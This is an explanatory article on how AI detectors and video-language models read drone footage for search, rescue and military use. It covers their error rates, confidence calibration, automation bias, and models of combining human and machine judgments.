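# AI analysis of drone video and the risks of trusting a machine's reading of evidence

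## How drone video is reviewed, and where AI enters

Drone video analysis turns footage from an uncrewed aircraft into statements that someone can act on, such as that a hiker is lying in a gully or that a storm has torn the roof off a house. Rescue teams, police forces, armies and utility companies all do it. For a long time, people did this only by watching the footage. Software now also searches the footage, marks objects and increasingly describes events in words, and a person then has to decide how much to rely on the result.

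The footage is either *full-motion video*, which is continuous video from an aircraft or drone, or photographs the drone takes at intervals. Analysts can study full-motion video live or after the flight. Mapping programs such as the one in Esri's *Introduction to Full Motion Video* show on a map the area the camera is filming, so the analyst knows which buildings are in view. *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (Murphy and Manzini, 2023) recommends photographs for wilderness searches where software will help review the imagery, partly because small drones usually take stills at a higher resolution than video.

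### From the camera to a decision

Murphy and Manzini also describe how a wilderness search usually runs, based on more than two dozen incidents. While the ground searchers are still checking in, a drone team may quickly map the area. The pilot then makes a hasty search of the most likely places, following roads, pipelines and open fields and watching the live video for the missing person. If that fails, drones fly a systematic pattern over whole sectors and photograph the ground from straight above. Trained team members then go through the photographs on a large monitor, a job they call squinting. When a squinter finds a sign of the missing person, ground searchers go to its coordinates.

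Military and police footage passes through much the same stages. Someone records it, and the choice of height, camera angle and hour already limits what anyone can find in it. Someone screens it, setting aside the stretches with nothing of interest and flagging particular spots in the rest. Someone then identifies the thing at each flagged spot, interprets what it is doing, and records a conclusion in a log, in a report or as a pin on a map. Finally, someone acts on that conclusion, for example by sending out a team, stopping a car or ordering a strike. The person who acts may never have watched the video. In *Airborne Full Motion Video Research Dataset*, written for the British defence laboratory Dstl, Dawson (2015) explained that military imagery analysts work to answer a customer's question. The customer receives their answer rather than the footage.

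Software can be used at any of these stages. An older guide to surveillance cameras, the British Home Office's *i-LIDS User Guide*, named two uses, live alerts to operators and faster searching after the event. The most common tool for both today is *object detection*, software that draws a box around a thing in an image and gives it a label and a *confidence score*. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a system in which one operator supervises several search drones and sets two confidence thresholds. When a detection scores above the higher threshold, the drone stops and alerts the operator, who has to approve the suspected target. A detection below the lower threshold does not count as a suspected target, so the operator's choice of that threshold determines which detections go unchecked.

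A *video-language model* can contribute to later steps of the review. It takes video frames and a question and answers in words, so it can identify what the video shows, interpret it or draft the conclusion. People have wanted such a tool for at least about a decade. C4ISRNET's *How full motion video is changing ISR* (2016) quoted Ron Krakower of the research company SRI International on searching six hours of video for the moments when someone gets out of a car.

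A *decision-support system* is software that gathers data and makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. Its usual safeguard is *human review*, in which a person checks the machine's output before anyone acts on it. *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes an example from the response to Hurricanes Debby and Helene. A model graded the damage to 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and people inspected every output before emergency managers received it.

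### Three questions about the same footage

A claim about drone footage may concern whether something is there, what it is, or what is happening or intended. A few seconds of video can settle one of these questions and leave the others open. For example, footage of a person crossing a field may show that they are carrying a long object, but not what it is or what they intend to do with it.

| Claim | What the pixels supply | What the viewer adds |
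|---|---|---|
| Something is there | A small patch that differs from the ground and moves between frames | The assumption that it is no shadow, glare or fault in the video |
| It is a person | An upright shape, a walking rhythm, a plausible size | Knowledge of how people look from above |
| The person is carrying a long object | A thin line that moves with the body | The assumption that the line belongs to the person and is solid |
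| The object is a rifle | Length and perhaps an outline | Beliefs about what people carry in this place; a spade or a tripod may fit as well |
| The person is about to attack | Direction and speed | Nearly everything: earlier footage, reports from the ground, expectation |

An analyst can be right about every row except the last, and the written conclusion tends to hide the error. A log entry such as "armed man approaching the road" doesn't show which words came from the image and which came from the analyst's expectations, and whoever acts on the entry relies on both.

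Official guidance on video quality draws part of the same distinction. The US standards agency NIST lists four levels of detail that users might need: that a person is present, the class of a target (a car or a van), its characteristics, and positive identification of a face, an object or a string of letters and numbers. Another US government guide, the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *VQiPS Discrimination Level*, warns that not every system needs to allow positive identification. Neither NIST's levels nor its *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan* (2019) includes intention. The plan, which sets the rules for a test of software that detects activities, defines an activity by visible movement or by interaction with an object. One example is a person opening the trunk of a car. A program could get a perfect score on that test without giving any clue to whether the person owns the car.

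In real searches, too, software can answer one question without answering another. Drones photographed the north face of Monviso, an Italian mountain, in the search for Nicola Ivaldo, a climber who had vanished in September 2024. According to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*, software flagged a cluster of red pixels that turned out to be the dead man's helmet. The software had answered only the first question, but that was enough to be useful. By contrast, *Experimental validation of UAV search and detection system in real wilderness environment* (2025) describes a field trial in which most pictures of groups showed the take-off site, where the two drone operators stood and volunteers visited them. A detector that marked those people would correctly label each one "person" but wouldn't help find anyone lost.

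### Why review is the bottleneck

It has become much easier to collect drone footage than to watch it. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Ukraine gave its allies access to an archive of more than two million hours of combat drone footage, which grows by over five terabytes a day. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to watch it all. The true total may well be higher, since a Ukrainian non-profit system that collects the feeds of over 15,000 drone crews had already reached two million hours by December 2024, its founder told Reuters (RNZ, 2024).

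Civilian work has the same problem on a smaller scale. Murphy and Manzini estimate that a wide-area survey produces between 1,000 and 50,000 images. At one minute each, 50,000 images would take one person about 21 forty-hour weeks to review. In the search for a family missing in the Siberian taiga since September 2025, the volunteer group LizaAlert gathered more than 90,000 images in just over 100 hours of flying, according to Kommersant's *Нейросеть проанализировала более 90 тысяч снимков в поисках Усольцевых* (2026). At the same pace, each hour of flying would require roughly fifteen hours of review. LizaAlert had a neural network review the images first, followed by a group of people.

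Delay matters as much as labour. Manzini and colleagues report that drone teams at recent disasters delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes of imagery a day and often had to carry it by hand to decision makers, who then saw it at least a day late. Automated flying will add to the volume. *When Drones Generate 6,000 Images, Who Looks at Them?* (McNabb, 2026) reports that Vikhyat Chaudhry of the inspection company Buzz Solutions said at a trade conference that more frequent inspections can generate 10 or 20 times more data.

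The 2023 search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who disappeared in the mountains of southern Nara, Japan, shows why software is appealing for reviewing drone video. Manzini and Murphy (2023), in *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, sampled the drone videos at two frames a second and got 18,759 images, too many to inspect by hand. A detector cut them to 1,377. People looked at all of those and passed four to the search teams. Neither the detector nor the searchers found her. No one knows whether any of the roughly 17,000 images the detector left unmarked held a trace of her. Screening carries this risk because people check the images the detector marks and not the rest.

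### What people do well, and what software does well

People are bad at watching video for long periods. Military analysts sometimes worked 12-hour shifts, and C4ISRNET called the process laborious and often ineffective. Squinters, who search drone photographs by eye, also get tired. Murphy and Manzini note that they miss objects and tend not to examine the whole image, which is a serious weakness when the target may be a few dozen pixels across in a large photograph. Software examines the whole of every image in the same way, from the first to the last.

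People are good at using context and purpose, and at handling things they have never seen before. A searcher who knows that the hiker was injured can look for a body in an odd position, half under a tree and covered in mud. A detector depends on its training pictures, and Manzini and Murphy found these a poor match for the task because the people in them often wear bright, clean clothes, stand in the open and even hold drone controllers. In the Wu-Murad footage, Manzini and Murphy's model frequently labelled rocks and branches as people and routinely failed to mark members of the search team.

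Video-language models blur this division of labour because they produce fluent statements about context and events, but fluency is a poor guide to accuracy. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in a quarter of cases, AI models could not identify basic details of police recordings, such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

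### Counting errors, and trusting too much or too little

A rock labelled as a person is a *false alarm*, a report of something that is not there. A search team member left unmarked is a *miss*, a failure to report something present. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of things present that the reader, human or program, finds. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct. Manzini and Murphy's model had a detection rate of 91% and a precision of 83% on a standard set of test photographs, under a scoring rule made for search and rescue, but its behaviour in Japan was hard to predict from those figures.

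Precision also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the target is in the footage. In most searches the base rate is very low, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026) cites a police search in which anomaly-detection programs had a precision below 3.5% on imagery taken from about 300 metres above forest, meaning that more than 96 of every 100 alerts were wrong.

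A person reviewing such output may show *automation bias*, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong output, as when the squinter accepts the box around a rock and a team climbs to it. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because no alert came, as when the squinter skips an unmarked frame with the hiker in it. Errors of omission are much harder to discover because no team goes to the spot and reports the mistake.

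*Algorithm aversion* is the reverse, rejecting a machine's output even when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. A squinter who has dismissed fifty rocks flagged by the AI may also dismiss the helmet it flags. Kahn and colleagues include a case involving the US Navy's Aegis weapons system in which bias against automation caused harm. People also misread footage without AI, and a machine has to do better than they do.

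A single wrong outcome does not prove either bias. Someone with no better information who follows a system that is right 95 times in 100 will be wrong the other five times, and may still have relied on it sensibly. Judging whether the reliance was excessive requires knowing how accurate the machine was, how accurate the person would have been alone, and what the person could see at the time.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

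Tests on labelled footage come closest to measuring the machine's accuracy, because the testers know what is in every frame and can count both misses and false alarms. The results hold only for similar footage, and the tests leave out the person who uses the output. Controlled experiments include that person. Researchers can give AI help to some participants and not others, and plant errors on purpose, to establish the effects of that help. But the volunteers may be less practised than working analysts, have less at stake, and see far more targets in an hour than a searcher sees in a year.

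Field studies take place under real conditions, but there is usually no known correct answer to check a reading against. If a search for a missing hiker fails, nobody can say whether the hiker was in the pictures. Investigations of strikes and wrongful arrests can trace one error in detail, including who looked at what and what they wrote down. They can show that a certain kind of failure happens, but not how often, because investigators seldom examine footage that somebody read correctly. Court rulings and official rules record what institutions require of a machine's reading, but finding out whether those requirements reduce errors takes tests, experiments and field studies.

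## How the software reads video, and how well it does on its own

Object detectors and video-language models process footage differently and make different errors. A detector may put a box around a rock, while a video-language model may describe an event that never took place.

### From a frame to a set of boxes

An object detector is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a network learns to tell whether a person is carrying a weapon. Engineers supply labelled pictures of people with and without weapons, rather than writing rules for what a weapon looks like, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels. The trained network then applies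 the same steps to every new frame.

The software usually starts by cutting each frame into tiles, then runs an object detector on each one. Many detectors take pictures 640 or 1,024 pixels on a side, whereas a frame from a 4K camera is 3,840 pixels wide. Shrinking that frame to 640 pixels wide would reduce a person 20 pixels tall to about three. The tiles overlap so that an object cut by the edge of one appears whole in the next.

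The network then extracts features from each tile. Its early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into larger ones, such as a wheel or a head and shoulders. For each position on a grid, the network proposes a box and gives a score between 0 and 1 for every type of object it was trained to detect. Most scores are close to zero, but a single car can produce many overlapping boxes with high scores.

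The program then removes duplicate boxes. The usual method keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any other box of the same type that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so identical boxes have an overlap of 1. Finally, the program discards every box whose score is below a threshold the operator or supplier has chosen. A lower threshold raises both the detection rate and the number of false alarms.

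Removing duplicates can go wrong in two ways. Becker, Bayer and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sliced Inference Pay Off?*, give the example of an object that lies across the edge of a tile. One tile yields a box around a fragment of the object, and its neighbour yields a box around the whole. The overlap is 0.41, below the usual limit of 0.5, so the software keeps both boxes and counts the object twice. A more aggressive rule merges separate objects that are close together, so in a search it could count two hikers huddled together as one. With one setting of the researchers' own merging method, the detection rate for objects with a neighbour of the same type fell by 20 to 25 percentage points.

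Tiling has been the standard remedy for small targets since *Slicing Aided Hyper Inference and Fine-tuning for Small Object Detection* (2022) reported gains of up to 6.8% on drone and satellite pictures. Becker and colleagues argue that much of this benefit comes from higher resolution. They tested detectors on VisDrone, a widely used set of labelled drone pictures, and scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. One small detector scored 33.7 on whole pictures at 1,280 pixels and 35.0 when they added tiles. Trained and run on whole pictures at 2,048 pixels, it scored 38.5. Tiles did help on aerial pictures several thousand pixels wide, which were too large for the researchers to train on whole. A supplier's claim that tiling improves detection therefore means little unless the supplier also gives the resolution used without tiles.

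The best set-up in the main VisDrone comparison had an average precision of 42.9. This measure combines precision at many different detection rates, and the version used here also penalises boxes that fit loosely, so the score does not mean that the set-up missed 57% of the objects. Average precision is good for ranking detectors, but an operator can't use it to work out how many alerts will be wrong.

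### Following one object through the video

A detector treats each frame as a separate picture. To follow a car from one frame to the next, a tracking program predicts where the car's box will move, compares that prediction with the boxes in the next frame, and gives the best match the same identity number. It may also compare colour and shape. If a box has no match for a while, the program drops its number.

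On a drone the camera moves too, so stationary objects appear to move across the picture. Many trackers estimate the camera's motion and subtract it. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (Angelidis, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 67 papers on aerial and related video, including a comparison of eight trackers with and without this correction. The correction improved the overall scores of all eight, but made them all worse where the rotation was out of the picture plane.

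Tracking errors accumulate. If a man walks under a tree and another comes out, the tracker may give the second man the first one's number, and every later log entry that treats them as the same man is wrong. In the data that Angelidis and colleagues collected, all 41 trackers did worse on long sequences than on short ones, and the median tracker kept only 34% of its short-sequence score. Cutting the frame rate from 30 to 10 frames a second did less harm, with the median tracker keeping 89% of its score.

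Finding a person or vehicle again after a long gap, or in another camera's footage, requires *re-identification*. A network converts each cropped picture into a list of numbers, and it is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. The program then ranks the stored pictures by their similarity to the one the user supplies. In one test, the median method ranked the right person first only 65% as often with pictures taken from 120 metres up as with pictures taken from 15 metres. The program also ranks some picture first even when the person sought appears nowhere in the archive.

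Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, used the same kind of ranking to match photographs of seized knives to a catalogue. Their system scored 85.7% on moderately difficult photographs and 63.4% on hard ones, which had odd angles, extreme lighting or partly hidden knives. Matching people has the added difficulty that they change their clothes.

### Turning video into words

A video-language model starts by selecting frames from the video. According to Google's developer guide, its Gemini models take one frame a second by default. An encoder turns each frame into *tokens*, the units a language model processes. In text, a token is typically a short word or part of a longer one. A Gemini frame becomes 258 tokens, or 66 at low resolution. The model receives these tokens with time stamps, sound and the user's question, and produces its answer one token at a time, each a likely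 continuation of everything before it. This procedure does not guarantee that every word of the answer corresponds to something in the frames.

An hour of video at one frame a second and 258 tokens a frame comes to about 929,000 tokens, close to the limit for a model that can take a million. Fitting in longer footage means using either fewer frames, which loses brief events, or fewer tokens per frame, which loses small things. Even at 258 tokens a frame, small things get very few. In the drone pictures in *MM-UAVBench* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the average marked person filled 0.2% of the frame, which would be about half a token if the tokens were spread evenly over the picture.

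Newer Gemini models offer a second mode that looks up parts of the video as needed and adjusts the frame rate and resolution to the question. Google says this improves quality on long videos by about 7% and uses up to 88% fewer tokens. It should help most when the question points to a particular moment. Asking whether anything unusual happened gives the model much less information about where to look.

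### Events that fall between frames

Much drone video runs at 30 frames a second, so a model that takes one frame a second never receives 29 of every 30. An event that lasts three tenths of a second has about a 30% chance of appearing in a sampled frame. If a man throws something from a car window, the frames before and after may both show an ordinary car on an ordinary road, and the model will describe only that. Google warns that fast action may lose detail at the default sampling rate.

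*Moment-Video* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness with 1,000 short videos, each with a question that depends on a brief event. The videos cover subjects such as sport, animals, industry and computer games rather than drone footage. In a sample the researchers timed, 88% of the decisive events lasted a second or less. People answered 84.3% of a sample of the questions correctly. The best of 34 models, Seed-2.0-Pro, scored 39.6%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 26.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 20.4%. The scoring was strict, since the researchers asked each multiple-choice question several times with the options shuffled (four times if it had four options), and a model had to answer correctly every time.

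More frames helped some models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 26.9% to 38.3% at five frames a second, but did not improve further at 16. Missing frames were only part of the problem. Human reviewers judged that the frames chosen at eight frames a second contained enough evidence to answer more than 90% of a sample of 300 questions, but the openly available models tested at that rate answered only 21% to 32% of those questions correctly.

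Software counts events much more accurately when it is given frames from the right moments. In *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026), supplying three frames around every bounce of a ball raised the share of exactly correct counts from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%. But an analyst would already have to know when the events happened to supply those frames. For important footage, it therefore makes sense to cut the video into short stretches and run each at a higher frame rate, despite the extra cost.

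### Accounts of things that did not happen

The opposite error is to report an event that is not in the video. For example, a man bends down beside a parked car to tie his shoe, and the model writes that he placed a package under the car. The sentence is specific and plausible, so a reader who has not watched the clip has no reason to doubt it.

*VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) counted such errors by having five models describe 500 videos, which ran from four seconds to 90 minutes and included some surveillance-style footage of abnormal events. Five people checked each sentence against the video. Gemini 3 Flash did best, but on average 24% of the sentences in its descriptions were wrong, and about 91% of its descriptions contained at least one wrong sentence. The worst model averaged 45% wrong sentences. The errors included wrong details as well as wholly invented events,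 and a large share were about actions, their order or their number.

Kim and colleagues also tested using a second model to check the first. The best checker, again Gemini 3 Flash, found on average 40% of the wrong sentences in a description, and only 55% of the sentences it flagged were really wrong. Models were also unreliable at checking their own sentences.

Software did somewhat better on police footage. Mustafa and Husain tested four systems on 27 published recordings from British officers' body-worn cameras, totalling 118 minutes. Each system had to list events of 16 types, such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser, and say when each occurred. The best system, which combined several models including GPT-5, scored 63.1 out of 100 on a measure of both detection rate and precision. The recordings did not support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to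 the wrong speaker. All four systems did worse on recordings that were long or had noisy sound. The test was small and had no human score for comparison, and because the footage was public, it may have been in some models' training data.

A system can also answer correctly while citing the wrong footage. *ForeSea* (2026) describes a surveillance search system that answered 66.0% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but the overlap between the time intervals it gave as evidence and the true ones averaged only 13.6%. When asked about an event that never happened, another model, VideoLLaMA3, gave a time for it.

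Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, found that models reading surveillance video also lean towards normal interpretations and often fail to detect crimes. They biased the final step towards crime, which improved detection scores by 11.8 points on low-resolution footage. An operator who adopts this method should check how it affects the number of false accusations.

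Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. *No Place to Hide* (2026) tested models on pairs of videos with controlled backgrounds. Recent models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, came much closer to human performance than the 15 models in its main comparison. The rates that Kim and colleagues measured are therefore probably too high for the best current systems, but the results on police footage are a reason not to assume that the rate is now zero.

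### Scores on drone footage

Dai and colleagues' test is the broadest of these on real drone imagery, with 5,702 multiple-choice questions about 1,549 video clips and 2,873 pictures. People answered a tenth of the questions and averaged 80.4%. The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 55.4%, just ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 54.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%. Scores varied widely between tasks.

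| Task | People | Best of 16 models on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Reading road signs and markings | 77% | 82% |
| Counting objects (two tasks) | 42% and 29% | 49% and 33% |
| Telling which way a vehicle is heading | 82% | 52% |
| Understanding what happens in an event | 97% | 73% |
| Putting events in order | 82% | 56% |
| Judging what someone intends | 89% | 58% |

The best models matched or beat people at reading signs and counting, though the human sample was small. They did much worse than people at judging what was happening and what someone intended, which are also the judgments that depend least on any single frame. The table slightly overstates the software's performance because it shows the best model's result for each task, and no one model was best at all of them.

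These models date from 2025, and Google's guide already lists several later releases, so the gap may well have narrowed. Making models bigger has not narrowed it much. Angelidis and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size added a median of 3.4 points on peer-reviewed aerial tests.

They also found that none of the 20 aerial benchmarks they audited both used video throughout and reported human and random-guess scores for each task. Many supposed video questions may not need video at all. On one general test, models kept 98% of their accuracy when the frames were shuffled. A high score on such a test does not show that a model can tell whether a man picked a bag up or put it down.

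### Why scores fall in use

Detectors do best when footage resembles their training pictures, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that performance can quickly degrade when it doesn't. Angelidis and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the same methods under easier and harder conditions, and found that accuracy fell in 315 of 318 evaluations across 19 such comparisons.

Height and target size account for some of the largest drops in detectors' scores. On one set of traffic footage, detectors kept a median of only 27% of their low-altitude score when the drone flew high, and 37% of their side-view score when the camera pointed straight down. On another set, detectors scored only 34% as high on extremely small objects as on normal-sized ones. A systematic wilderness search produces straight-down views from high up.

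Flying higher does not always lower the software's scores. In one set of pictures taken over water, the software scored best on those from the highest flights, perhaps because they also differed in camera angle and in the objects shown. At night, objects in the traffic footage were easier to detect but harder to track.

Images from heat cameras have no colour for a detector to use, and a person may stand out brightly against cold ground before dawn but almost vanish against warm rock in the afternoon. A detector trained on colour photographs therefore needs new training and new tests on heat images. Rain, haze and snow also cause trouble by hiding edges or covering the ground with a surface that was absent from the training pictures.

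Unfamiliar places add errors, like the rocks and branches that the detector labelled as people in Nara. In one experiment, training a detector first on ground-level pictures from the same region raised its aerial score from 33.2 to 44.8, though part of that gain may come from having more training data rather than from local knowledge. A rescue team in a new valley rarely has such pictures, but before the search it can fly the drone over its own volunteers, in clothing and positions like those of the missing person, and count how many the software finds.

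### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

A detector's confidence score looks like a probability, but its scale can be arbitrary because it depends on the training and on later processing. For example, Becker and colleagues' merging method averages an object's score from the whole picture with its score from the tiles. If the whole picture gives the object 0.8 and the tiles give nothing, the merged score is 0.4. The ordinary method of removing duplicates would leave the same object, in the same pixels, at 0.8.

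A detector's score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the detector is right. For example, about 80% of alerts that score about 0.8 should be correct. The only way to find out is to check many such alerts against the truth and count how many are correct. If only 50% are, the supplier can relabel the score as 0.5.

Even a calibrated score can become misleading when the base rate (here, the share of image patches that contain a person) changes. Suppose a detector gives a high score to 90% of patches that contain a person and to 0.9% of those that don't. The supplier tests it on 1,000 patches with people and 1,000 without. It gives high scores to 900 of the first group and nine of the second, so 99% of the high-scoring patches contain a person. A search team then runs the same detector, with the same scoring, on footage with ten patches that contain a person and 100,000 that don't. It gives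 high scores to nine patches with people and 900 without, so 99% of the high-scoring patches don't contain a person.

Confidence scores therefore need to be calibrated on footage like that being analysed, with a similar camera, height, terrain and rarity of targets. Few teams will have enough labelled footage to do this well. Without it, the score is still useful for deciding which alerts to look at first, but not for deciding how much to trust them. Similarly, when a video-language model writes that a man is "clearly" armed, the word "clearly" is also generated text and needs checking like the rest.

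### What tests of software alone leave out

All these scores measure the output before human review. A reviewer might catch nearly all the invented events or none of them. Mustafa and Husain say that their design ends with a human reviewer, but that they did not test that stage or measure whether people could spot the errors. Records show that British police forces already use their knife-matching tool, but not how often its matches are right in the field.

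Two programs that make the same number of errors can give a reviewer very different amounts of work. If the software mistakenly draws a box around a rock, the reviewer can dismiss it at a glance. To check a sentence saying that a bag changed hands, the reviewer has to find the right moment and watch it, which takes longer if the model gave the wrong time. To check that a summary left nothing out, the reviewer has to watch the whole video, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

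The tests also give the software hints it would not get in a real task. A multiple-choice question about a collision reveals that there may have been one, and most test clips contain something worth asking about. In a real search, the software would have to go through hours of footage of empty hillside without such hints.

A detector that scores better on its own does not always improve the combined results of the software and a human reviewer. If a new detector finds ten more hikers in the test pictures, and all ten are in bright jackets on open ground, a person reviewing the same pictures would probably have found them anyway.

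## When a person and a machine should do better together: the theory

A human reviewer can improve on a detector only by correctly reading some images that the detector gets wrong. How often that happens depends on how well each tells people from rocks, and on whether both mistake the same rocks for people. Signal detection theory provides a way to measure how well one reader, human or machine, tells targets from background, and Bayes' rule can combine two readings of the same image.

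### Sensitivity and threshold

In signal detection theory, every image gives the reader some amount of evidence that a person is there. Images that show a person give more on average, but the amounts vary, so a pale rock may give more than a hiker in deep shade. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a reader by two quantities. *Sensitivity* is the gap between the average evidence from images with a person and the average from images without one, in units of the spread around each average. The *threshold* is the amount of evidence above which the reader reports a person.

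Suppose a detector flags 90% of the images that contain a person and 2% of those that don't. If the evidence follows a bell curve of the same width in both cases, the detector's sensitivity is about 3.3. Lowering the threshold until the detector flags 10% of the empty images would raise its detection rate to 98%, but it would be no better at telling people from rocks. A supplier's detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

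The same distinction applies to people. Suppose a squinter finds 90% of targets at the start of a shift and 70% at the end. The squinter may have lost sensitivity or become stricter about what to report. A loss of sensitivity tends to raise the number of false alarms, while a stricter threshold lowers it. Skinner and Giesbrecht point out that many experiments on long watches produce so few false alarms that researchers can't tell which happened. The remedies differ, since a tired squinter needs a break and an overly strict one needs to be told to report doubtful images.

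### Combining two readings

Bayes' rule is simplest when it uses odds. A chance of one in 1,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 999. To update the odds after a reading, multiply them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely that reading is when the target is there than when it isn't:

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × likelihood ratio

The detector above flags 90% of images with a person and 2% of the others, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/2, or 45. If a reviewer says "person" for 90% of images with a person and 5% of the others, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. When the detector flags an image and the reviewer says "person", the odds that the image shows a person rise by a factor of 45 × 18, or 810.

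Multiplying both ratios is correct only if the two readers' errors are independent given the truth. Among images with no person, the reviewer must be no more likely to make a mistake when the detector raises a false flag, and among images with a person, no more likely to miss the person when the detector does. The two will still agree often because both respond to what is really there, and this agreement does not make the multiplication wrong.

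In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) start from the same assumption, and note that it describes an idealised case in which neither reader can see the other's answer. A reviewer looking at a box the detector has drawn can already see the machine's answer.

Their analysis also shows that any gain has to come from cases where the person and the machine disagree. When they agree and the final decision follows them, the combination does no better than either one alone. The combination beats the machine if the person corrects its errors more often than they overrule its right answers. It beats the person if they accept more useful corrections than errors from the machine. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, in which a machine much better than the people using it can discourage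 them from making the corrections that the combination needs.

### A search of 6,000 images

In an illustrative example, a drone takes 6,000 photographs of a valley, and six show a missing person. The odds that any one image shows her are therefore 1 to 999. One person would need 50 hours to look at each image for 30 seconds.

The team runs the detector first. On average it flags 5.4 of the six images that show her and 120 of the 5,994 that don't, so about 4% of the roughly 125 flags are correct. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 999 by the likelihood ratio of 45 gives odds of about 1 to 22. Reviewing the flags takes about an hour.

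The reviewer confirms 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, which leaves 4.9 true reports and 6 false ones. This raises precision from 4% to about 45%.

This result assumes that the reviewer rejects the detector's false flags as reliably as any other empty image. But the detector flags rocks and fallen logs that look like a body from above, and the reviewer may well mistake them for one too. If that happens 40% of the time, the reviewer confirms 48 false flags instead of six, precision is about 9%, and the likelihood ratio of the reviewer's "yes" falls from 18 to 2.25. Ground searchers then have about 53 reports to check rather than 11, with the same number of true ones among them.

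Testing the detector and the reviewer separately would not reveal this problem, because each could score the same as before. To find it, the team would have to test the reviewer on the detector's false flags.

| Method | Hours of viewing | True reports (of 6) | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 0 | 5.4 | 120 | 4% |
| Person views every image | 50 | 5.4 | 300 | 2% |
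| Person checks the flags, independent errors | 1 | 4.9 | 6 | 45% |
| Person checks the flags, lookalikes | 1 | 4.9 | 48 | 9% |
| Team reports an image if either one says "person", independent errors | 50 | 5.9 | 414 | 1% |

The table also shows that checking only the flags finds fewer targets. The detector and the reviewer each find 90% of the targets alone, but together they find 81%, because both have to spot a target for it to count. Campagner and colleagues note that requiring both to agree can give more correct decisions when targets are rare, while accepting a detection from either can do so when targets are common. Here, accepting a detection from either finds nearly every target, but someone has to view all 6,000 images and the ground searchers get more than 400 false reports.

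On average, the detector fails to flag 0.6 of the six true images, and even a perfect reviewer of the flags can't recover them. Skipping any one unflagged image carries little risk, since it has only about one chance in 9,800 of showing the missing person, but together the unflagged images contain a tenth of the true ones. Viewing them all would take the 49 hours that the detector saved. Lowering the detector's threshold would take less time. If the detector flags 10% of the empty images and finds 98% of the true ones, the team has about 605 flags to view, which takes five hours, and only 0.12 true images go unflagged on average.

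Six images of the same person may offer little safety margin, because whatever hides her in one may hide her in all of them. She is wearing the same clothes in each and may be under the same tree. The team needs only one of the images, so if the detector's misses were independent, it would miss her completely in about one in a million searches. In the worst case, the detector finds either all six images or none, and the chance of missing her completely is 10%.

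### Counting the same evidence twice

A detector flags a log as a possible body. A reviewer sees that the log has the outline of a body and takes the flag as further proof. If the detector flagged the log because of that outline, the reviewer has counted one piece of evidence twice. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a mathematical model of this mistake, which economists call correlation neglect.

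In the model, a person and an AI each have a set of cues about a yes-or-no question. *Overlap* is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. *Trust* is how much weight the person gives the AI's evidence, with 1 meaning full weight. A person who ignores the overlap adds up the evidence as

person's evidence + trust × AI's evidence

where each term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying ratios, so at full trust this person is using the multiplication rule for independent readings where it doesn't apply.

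Kong and colleagues proved that a weak enough AI makes someone who counts shared evidence twice less accurate whenever the overlap is greater than 1 minus half the trust. At full trust, this means the person already has more than half of the AI's cues. If a person is right 80% of the time alone, trusts the AI fully and already has 90% of its cues, then by the formulas an AI that is right 57% of the time lowers the person's accuracy to 79.6%. An AI that is right 67% of the time lowers it further, to 79.0%, because it gives the person more evidence to count twice and not enough new evidence to make up for it.

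Beyond that point, further improvement in the AI helps. Once the AI is right more than about 77% of the time, the person does better with it than alone, but above about 81% the AI alone does better than the two together. The combination is therefore the best choice only in a narrow band. With 30% overlap the band is much wider, and the combination beats both the person and the AI until the AI alone is right about 90% of the time.

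The harm in this example is only about one percentage point, so the narrow band is the more important result. It suggests that an AI trained to find what people miss could help them more than a higher-scoring one that finds what they would have found anyway. These figures assume that "yes" and "no" are equally common. Kong and colleagues also proved that wherever the person or the AI alone does at least as well as the combination under that assumption, the same is true at every other base rate. The combination's advantage is therefore harder to get when the target is rare.

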